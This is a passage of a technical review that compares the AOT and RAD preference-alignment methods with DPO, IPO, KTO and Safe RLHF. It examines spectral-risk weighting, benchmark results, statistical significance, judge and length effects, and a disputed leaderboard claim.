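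This comes from an approximation. Computing the exact gradient of a quantile requires dividing by the density of costs at that quantile, but Chittepu and colleagues leave the density out because it is unknown. If it were included and every quantile were better than the reference, the bonuses would add up to a constant minus the cost itself, which is the signal that Safe RLHF uses. Density is lowest in the tails, so the missing factor matters most for rare, severe harm, the case that motivates the method.

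### Quantile weights and spectral risk

RAD can put more emphasis on the tail by weighting the quantiles. The weighted improvement is

$$S_w=\int_0^1 w(p)\,\big(Q_{C_{\text{ref}}}(p)-Q_{C_\theta}(p)\big)_+dp,$$

where $w$ is never negative and integrates to one. $D_w$ is the matching deterioration. In training, each $a_i$ gets multiplied by the weight at its quantile.

The weights connect dominance with spectral risk measures, which summarise a cost distribution by a weighted average of its quantiles, $\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(p)\,Q_C(p)\,dp$, with weights that never decrease towards the high costs. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives the average cost of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, or conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 90 percent level. Because any number is its positive part minus its negative part,

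$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}})-\rho_w(C_\theta)=S_w-D_w.$$

If $S_w\ge\kappa$ and $D_w=0$, the risk falls by at least $\kappa$. If $D_w$ exceeds $S_w$, the risk rises. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as universal control over spectral risk measures. The control is universal in that a user can pick any of these measures, but a model trained with one set of weights has no guarantee for another unless full dominance holds.

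Full dominance ensures that no spectral risk increases, but it is a stricter condition than that. Suppose the reference policy's costs are 0 and 10 and the trained policy's costs are 1 and 8, each with probability one half. The larger cost fell by 2 while the smaller rose by only 1, and every spectral risk gives the larger cost at least as much weight, so every spectral risk is lower for the trained policy. Dominance still fails because the smaller cost rose. Someone who cares only about spectral risk has no reason to object to the trained policy.

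The constraint's direction is a problem when the trained policy's worst tenth becomes worse than the reference policy's at every quantile. All the relevant weights $a_i$ are then close to zero, so the CVaR version gives almost no signal to correct the policy.

### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on example answers from the Alpaca dataset to get the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on preference pairs from BeaverTails. They then trained RAD with seven weightings, and Safe RLHF as a baseline, running each three times.

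The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The share of weight on the worst tenth of costs comes from each weighting's formula and settings.

| Weighting | Weight on worst tenth | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
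|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Wang | 14% | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 19% | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 27% | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| VaR, smoothed | 41% | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Safe RLHF's responses were safe in 93 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the reference policy. All the RAD models also improved greatly on the reference policy. The uniform version, which is the plain dominance objective, did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. The clearest gains came from the power and exponential weightings. This suggests that emphasizing the tail helped more than replacing the average with a comparison of quantiles.

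Many of the HarmBench differences are small compared with the variation between runs. CVaR's win rate, for example, had a standard deviation of 7.8 points. RAD uses REINFORCE, while Safe RLHF uses an algorithm with a separate critic network, so some of the difference between them may come from the optimiser rather than the constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues also report $S-D$, which they call the dominance difference, for pairs of models. It equals the difference in average cost up to a constant factor, so it can rule out dominance but cannot show that $D$ is zero. The CVaR model does not dominate Safe RLHF, because its average cost was higher by 12.5 units, with a standard deviation of 2.8. It was better by 56.6 units on its own weighted measure. Every RAD model had a lower average cost than the reference policy, which is consistent with dominance but does not establish it.

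In the VaR, CVaR and linear versions, greater safety came with some loss of helpfulness. Their responses scored lower than Safe RLHF's on the reward model, which measures helpfulness, while the other versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

### The two designs compared

| | AOT | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in training | Stored responses | New responses, two per prompt |
| Score | Log-ratio | Output of a learned cost model |
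| Comparison | Chosen with rejected log-ratios, or trained with reference margins | Trained policy's costs with the reference policy's |
| Models in use | Trained model and reference policy | The same two, plus a reward model and a cost model |
| Hardware reported | Eight H100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model | Two A100 GPUs for a 3-billion-parameter model |

AOT is simpler to run than RAD, which needs two more models before it can start and has to generate text token by token. Generating text is much slower than computing the probability of existing text. Melnyk and colleagues trained each model on UltraFeedback with AOT in about an hour, but Chittepu and colleagues give no training times for RAD, so the size of the difference is unclear. RAD needs less memory than Safe RLHF, which took four A100s because of its critic network.

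In return, dominance in RAD's sense would describe the model's behaviour. The trained policy's responses would exceed any given cost no more often than the reference policy's. Dominance in AOT's sense describes how training changed the probabilities of text that the model may never write. RAD's version still pools all the sampled prompts, so good results on some subjects can hide bad results on another, as they can with AOT's sorted loss.

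RAD's statement also depends on its cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry objective, which allows all the costs on a prompt to shift by a constant that can differ between prompts. These shifts cancel when the two policies' average costs are compared, but they can change a comparison of quantiles. Suppose the reference policy's costs are 0 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, and the trained policy's are 1 and 0. The sorted lists are equal, so weak dominance holds. Subtracting 1 from every cost on prompt B changes no preference between answers to the same prompt, but the sorted lists become 0, 0 for the reference policy and −1, 1 for the trained policy, and dominance fails. Labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe would reduce this freedom to shift costs by fixing the zero point.

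The cost model provides the training signal and is also used to measure the share of safe responses, so a harmful response that it wrongly rates as harmless improves both the training score and the measured safety. HarmBench provides a partial check because it uses a different judge. On HarmBench, the VaR model beat Safe RLHF more often than it lost, although the cost model had rated the VaR model's BeaverTails responses as the least safe of any RAD version. Both results can be right because the prompts differ, but they show that the ranking of these models can depend on the prompts and the judge.

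## The reported gains and whether they hold

Most of the evidence that AOT improves a model comes from experiments that Melnyk and colleagues ran in spring 2024. They used five models of seven or eight billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But how AOT compares with other losses still matters to anyone choosing a loss for a new model.

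### AlpacaEval scores on five base models

Melnyk and colleagues trained five base models on UltraFeedback Binarized with LoRA, once with each of five methods, and set beta to 0.01 throughout. Their main measure was the win rate against GPT-4's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions. They used the freely available Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge for all five models. To save money, they also used GPT-4 as a judge only for Merlinite-7B, an instruction-tuned variant of Mistral-7B.

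| Method | Merlinite, GPT-4 judge | Merlinite | OpenHermes | Starling | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired AOT | 31.3 | 48.4 | 22.5 | 34.4 | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Paired AOT | 29.9 | 44.3 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 43.1 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 36.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 28.8 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 35.7 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 27.4 |
| Base model | 17.1 | 28.8 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 25.6 |

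Both AOT variants beat DPO, IPO and KTO on all five base models. With the Llama judge, unpaired AOT beats the better of DPO and IPO by 2.6 to 5.8 points, and paired AOT does so by 0.4 to 6.5. This consistency is the best evidence for AOT. If paired AOT, DPO and IPO were equally good and their errors were independent, paired AOT would have a 1 in 243 chance of beating the other two on all five models.

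The gains are consistent, so luck is unlikely to explain them, but bias still could. All five comparisons use the same dataset, judge and training settings, so anything in these that favoured AOT would favour it in all five.

The Starling results in the table also look odd. DPO and IPO have the same AlpacaEval score and the same scores on four of the six other benchmarks, including 69.8 on GSM8K. On the other base models, the two methods share at most one score. The matching scores may be a coincidence or a copying error.

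### Academic benchmarks

AOT and DPO are practically tied on the six other benchmarks, which test knowledge, common sense, mathematics and the tendency to repeat falsehoods. For each of the five base models, the six-benchmark averages of both AOT variants are within 0.3 points of DPO's. For Merlinite, the average is 65.0 for paired AOT, 64.8 each for unpaired AOT, DPO and KTO, 63.9 for IPO and 61.4 for the base model.

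The small differences that recur do not all favor the same method. With each of the five base models, unpaired AOT scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests for falsehoods, and 0.1 to 1.3 points lower on GSM8K. GSM8K has about 1,320 test problems, so a single score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

The ties count slightly in AOT's favor, because preference training can weaken a model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts, their method, OTPO, lowered the GSM8K score from 75.6 to 70.5, while DPO lowered it only to 75.0. AOT shows no such loss on the benchmarks that Melnyk and colleagues used.

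### Results on unpaired data

Melnyk and colleagues also trained Merlinite on HelpSteer and BeaverTails with unpaired AOT and with KTO, but they report only the academic benchmarks for these models, not AlpacaEval.

| Benchmark | HelpSteer, AOT | HelpSteer, KTO | BeaverTails, AOT | BeaverTails, KTO | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag | 63.5 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
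| MMLU | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.6 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| GSM8K | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 45.2 |

Melnyk and colleagues conclude that AOT does better overall. Its average is only 0.2 points higher on HelpSteer. On BeaverTails it is 2.1 points higher, but entirely because of TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, both averages are 66.7.

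The 12.8-point difference on TruthfulQA is too large to be sampling error. BeaverTails is a safety dataset, so AOT may have learned more from it than KTO about which statements to avoid. KTO may also have changed the model less at this beta, since it raised the TruthfulQA score by only 1.5 points when trained on BeaverTails, compared with 6.7 on UltraFeedback. Each result comes from a single run. Repeating both methods at several values of beta would help separate these explanations.

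KTO is also a weak baseline here, since both density-ratio methods clearly beat it in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments on data with one response per prompt. These results don't settle the earlier worry about splitting ratings at the median either, because the problem would probably not show up on benchmarks with fixed correct answers.

### The two judges

Melnyk and colleagues justify using the cheaper Llama judge by pointing out that it ranks the Merlinite models in the same order as GPT-4. But the margins differ between the judges. Unpaired AOT leads DPO by 11.6 points with the Llama judge and by only 3.9 with GPT-4.

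The paper attributes the higher scores to inflation by the Llama-3 judge. This inflation is not uniform, because switching to GPT-4 as judge narrows some gaps and widens others. IPO's lead over DPO falls from 6.3 points to 0.3, while DPO's lead over the base model rises from 8.0 to 10.3. DPO achieves 41 percent of unpaired AOT's improvement over the base model with Llama-3 as judge, and 73 percent with GPT-4.

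The two judges also score base models differently. With a GPT-4 model as judge, Li and colleagues report 22.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 15.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, before any further training. The Llama judge gave the same two models 25.4 and 25.6. The 7.5-point gap between the models almost disappears with the Llama judge, though the two groups may have generated the answers with different settings.

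For four of the five base models, the paper reports results only from the Llama judge. If switching to GPT-4 as judge shrank AOT's lead over DPO by the same factor on those models as on Merlinite, the lead would be only about one to two points.

### Sampling error on 805 questions

A score based on 805 questions would change somewhat with a different set of similar questions. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of unpaired AOT's score with GPT-4 as judge is

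$$\sqrt{\frac{0.313\times0.687}{805}}\approx0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. For DPO it is also about 1.6. AlpacaEval can give partial credit when the judge is unsure, which makes the error smaller, so these figures are upper limits.

The standard error of the difference depends on how often the two models win on the same questions. If their results were independent, it would be about 2.3 points, and a lead of 3.9 points would not be significant at the 5 percent level. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because some questions are harder for both models, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the 95 percent interval for the lead would run from 0.8 to 7.0 points.

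By the same calculation, unpaired AOT's lead of 3.6 points over IPO is significant, but paired AOT's leads of 2.2 over IPO and 2.5 over DPO are not. The calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the GPT-4 scores come from one run per method.

### Four training runs per method

Melnyk and colleagues repeated training and evaluation four times for each method on Merlinite. They used only the Llama judge for this, because repeating the GPT-4 evaluation would have cost too much.

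| Method | Score in the main results | Mean of four runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired AOT | 48.4 | 48.1 | 0.35 |
| Paired AOT | 44.3 | 46.8 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 43.1 | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| DPO | 36.8 | 39.2 | 2.35 |
| KTO | 35.7 | 33.8 | 1.23 |

Unpaired AOT scores 8.9 points higher than DPO on average (standard error 1.2), and paired AOT scores 7.6 points higher (standard error 1.4). Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

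The advantage over IPO is much less certain. Paired AOT leads IPO by 1.1 points, but the standard error is about as large, so the 95 percent interval runs from −1.5 to 3.7. Unpaired AOT leads by 2.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, which, with so few runs, is right at the 5 percent significance threshold.

IPO, a pairwise loss that involves no sorting, also beats DPO by 6.5 points, which is most of AOT's 8.9-point lead. That lead therefore doesn't measure what dominance contributes, because DPO at these settings was a weak baseline by this judge's scores.

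Unpaired AOT also compares better with IPO and DPO in the main results than in the four-run averages. IPO and DPO scored about 2.5 points below their averages there, while unpaired AOT scored 0.3 points above its own. If GPT-4 judged those same trained models, its scores probably overstate unpaired AOT's lead too.

Melnyk and colleagues highlight how little unpaired AOT varied between runs, but four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value were 1 point, four runs would give an estimate of 0.35 or less about 5 percent of the time. If it were 1 point for all five methods in the table, at least one would have an estimate that low about 24 percent of the time. Unpaired AOT may be more stable than the other methods, but this is only moderate evidence for it.

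### The shared beta

Melnyk and colleagues varied beta up to 0.5 for AOT, DPO, IPO and KTO, and found that higher values generally gave lower AlpacaEval scores. They therefore chose 0.01 for every experiment.

This choice of beta does not obviously put DPO at a disadvantage, since DPO uses beta in the same way as AOT's logistic loss. Li and colleagues tried betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO and also chose 0.01 for Llama-3-8B. They chose 0.1 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, so the best value depends on the model.

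The comparison with IPO and KTO is harder to interpret because beta plays a different role in each of those losses, so using the same beta for every method doesn't give each method its best setting.

Using the same beta also doesn't ensure that the models move equally far from the reference policy. AOT's wider gaps between chosen and rejected log-ratios on held-out pairs suggest that its models moved further. Since lower betas allow more movement and gave higher scores, part of AOT's advantage may come from moving further rather than from comparing quantiles. Training DPO with betas below 0.01, or comparing scores at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, would show how much of the lead remains.

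Tuning may also have favoured AOT in a smaller way. Besides beta, Melnyk and colleagues compared penalties, batch sizes and sorting methods for AOT on the same AlpacaEval questions they used for the final results. They describe no similar search for DPO, IPO or KTO. Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. With three equally good options and independent errors of 1.5 points, the best score would be too high by about 1.3 points on average.

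### Answer length

Language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long. Melnyk and colleagues appear to report raw win rates in their main results, since paired AOT's score there, 29.9, matches the raw win rate of their leaderboard entry. That entry's length-controlled win rate is 31.7.

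The length-controlled rate is the higher of the two, so long answers do not explain this model's score against GPT-4. But length could explain part of AOT's lead over DPO if AOT's answers were longer. The published tables give neither answer lengths nor length-controlled rates for DPO, IPO or KTO.

Length could easily account for a lead of 3.9 points. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO and with a version that penalises length. The length-penalised model's answers were 15 percent shorter on average. Its raw win rate was 4.9 points lower (22.5 against 27.5), but its length-controlled win rate was 0.3 points higher.

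In the same study, AOT's answers were about 1 percent shorter than DPO's. This suggests that AOT has no strong general tendency to produce longer answers, although the result could differ with the data and settings from 2024.

### The "highest 7B model" claim

In their preprint, Melnyk and colleagues place their AOT model "among the highest" seven-billion-parameter models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The NeurIPS version calls it "the highest 7B model at the time of writing", but the leaderboard in the preprint, dated 22 May 2024, contradicts that claim.

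| Leaderboard entry | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-7B, with beam search | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Storm-7B | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| ExPO + SPPO-Mistral7B-PairRM | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| merlinite-7B-AOT | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B v0.1 | 30.9 | 22.2 |
| SPPO-Mistral7B-PairRM | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 30.2 | 15.8 |

Storm-7B is ahead by 17 points on the length-controlled rate and by more than 22 on the raw rate. Beam search, which considers several continuations at once when writing an answer, adds about three points to both. A third entry with 7B in its name is slightly ahead on the length-controlled rate, and a fourth on the raw rate.

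A narrower claim might be defensible, that AOT produced the best seven-billion-parameter model trained in a single round. The preprint's introduction adds that the model got its score "without using any iterative training process", meaning repeated rounds in which a model generates new answers and trains on them. The narrower claim could hold if all the entries above AOT used several rounds, but the leaderboard does not list training methods. The NeurIPS version omits the qualification about iterative training and makes the stronger claim.

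It is also unclear which model the entry refers to. Melnyk and colleagues say it is their best model, trained with unpaired AOT, and that it improved on Merlinite's score by 83 percent. That improvement matches unpaired AOT's score of 31.3, but the entry lists a raw win rate of 29.9, which matches paired AOT and would be an improvement of 75 percent.

The table also shows the limits of AlpacaEval. The AOT model ranks above the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with nearly twice its raw win rate, but few people would call it the more capable model. A judge's preference reflects the style and completeness of an answer as well as its correctness. AlpacaEval can detect a change in how a model answers, but a gain of a few points is weak evidence that the answers are more useful to people.

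### An independent comparison on HelpSteer2

Li and colleagues compared sixteen losses, including AOT as a baseline for their own method. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 9,100 prompts from HelpSteer2, a later dataset than the HelpSteer used in the AOT experiments. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses.

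The table lists all their results on AlpacaEval, ordered by length-controlled win rate, with a GPT-4 model as judge.

| Loss | Main idea | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTPO | Weights tokens by optimal transport | 29.64 | 29.54 |
| BCO | Classifies responses as chosen or rejected | 29.23 | 28.76 |
| RSO | Uses a hinge instead of the logistic function | 28.93 | 28.80 |
| R-DPO | Models errors in the labels | 28.66 | 28.34 |
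| CDPO | Smooths the labels | 28.62 | 28.52 |
| AOT | Sorts before comparing | 28.55 | 27.83 |
| LDDPO | Gives less weight to the excess length of a response | 28.55 | 28.54 |
| SPPO | Pushes rewards towards fixed values | 28.48 | 28.13 |
| LR-DPO | Penalises length | 28.23 | 22.53 |
| DPO | Compares the two responses in a pair | 27.91 | 27.45 |
| NCA | Trains on absolute likelihoods | 27.72 | 27.82 |
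| RPO | Adds ordinary training on chosen responses | 27.43 | 27.41 |
| EXO | Reverses the KL divergence | 27.22 | 26.82 |
| SamPO | Samples equal numbers of tokens | 26.95 | 27.16 |
| SimPO | Divides by length, without a reference policy | 26.77 | 27.25 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | 25.02 | 26.06 |
| None | Base model | 22.92 | 22.57 |

AOT beat DPO by 0.6 points on the length-controlled rate and by 0.4 on the raw rate. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6, so this is a tie. It is also some evidence against a large general advantage for AOT. If the true lead here were 3.9 points, as measured with GPT-4 on Merlinite, the raw lead of 0.4 would be more than two standard errors below that.

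The other differences may also be mostly noise. The sixteen length-controlled rates have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about what sampling error alone would produce if the losses were equally good and their results had a correlation of 0.5. IPO is the most likely exception, since it came last among the trained models. In the AOT experiments, however, it was the strongest rival on Merlinite and level with DPO on Llama-3-8B, so a loss's rank in one study is weak evidence of its rank in another.

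Li and colleagues chose their general training settings using DPO and applied them to most other losses, so these settings would favour DPO over AOT if they favoured either. Their description of AOT, in which chosen rewards dominate rejected ones, fits the unpaired variant, but it closely follows the AOT paper's abstract and so doesn't establish which variant they ran. They used Hugging Face's alignment handbook, which relies on TRL, and in the 2025 versions of TRL the plain `aot` option selected the paired variant. If they ran paired AOT, their result would be consistent with the 2024 result on the same base model, where paired AOT led DPO by only 0.5 points with the Llama judge.

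### Why AOT and DPO may have tied

The training recipe limited how much the results of the AOT and DPO losses could differ. One pass through the HelpSteer2 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 71 updates. Each batch was split across four GPUs, so each sort covered at most 32 pairs, and fewer if the GPUs accumulated gradients over smaller batches. Sorting fewer pairs at a time makes AOT more like DPO.

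The models probably did not change much during training either. In a related analysis of a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, Li and colleagues found a typical reward margin of about 0.12 for OTPO and a smaller one for DPO. If this margin includes the factor beta, as implicit rewards usually do, the logistic loss gives a typical pair a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. With weights this similar across pairs, sorting hardly changes the updates.

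In the AOT experiments, by contrast, the plotted margins span hundreds of units. The two studies are therefore compatible, since AOT may help when training moves a model far from its reference policy and make almost no difference otherwise. To test this, one could train models with AOT and DPO on the same data for different lengths of time and see whether the gap in their scores grows with KL divergence from the reference policy.

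### Data and adoption

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Li and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO on its own answers to HelpSteer2 prompts, and its raw AlpacaEval score rose by 9.7 points, from 15.1 to 24.8. Melnyk and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback's stored responses, and its score rose by 3.2 points with DPO and 8.7 with unpaired AOT. The judges differ, so these gains are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that someone who can generate and score new responses may gain more from doing so than from replacing DPO with AOT.

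Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study that did not include AOT, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. In one task, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summarising news articles. Ordinary training on the Reddit examples gave a win rate of 36 percent against human-written summaries. Training on news summaries written by a larger model raised it to 83 percent. DPO, KTO and two other preference methods scored between 78.5 and 83 percent with that synthetic data, so changing the data had about ten times the effect of changing the loss.

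Karouzos and colleagues also found that the synthetic data made the model's answers much less varied, a drawback that a win rate does not measure. The AOT experiments did not measure variety, and they included no comparison of the Llama judge with human annotators. Karouzos and colleagues did make that comparison for their own judge, on another task. Their judge agreed with the annotators 62 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

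Companies have adopted AOT to some extent. In a talk for an industry audience, *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Mroueh describes its inclusion in TRL and its use in industrial training. The abstract repeats the AOT paper's benchmark claims without new measurements, so it is evidence that people use the method, but not that it works better than DPO.

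None of these later studies replicates the 2024 experiments by training the same base models on UltraFeedback again. A useful replication would tune beta separately for each method, report length-controlled win rates and use a stronger judge than Llama-3-70B. If scores vary between runs by about 1.5 points, ten runs per method would detect a true difference of two points about 80% of the time. Training and evaluating each model took two hours in the 2024 experiments, so ten runs each of unpaired AOT, DPO and IPO would take about 60 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, plus tuning time.
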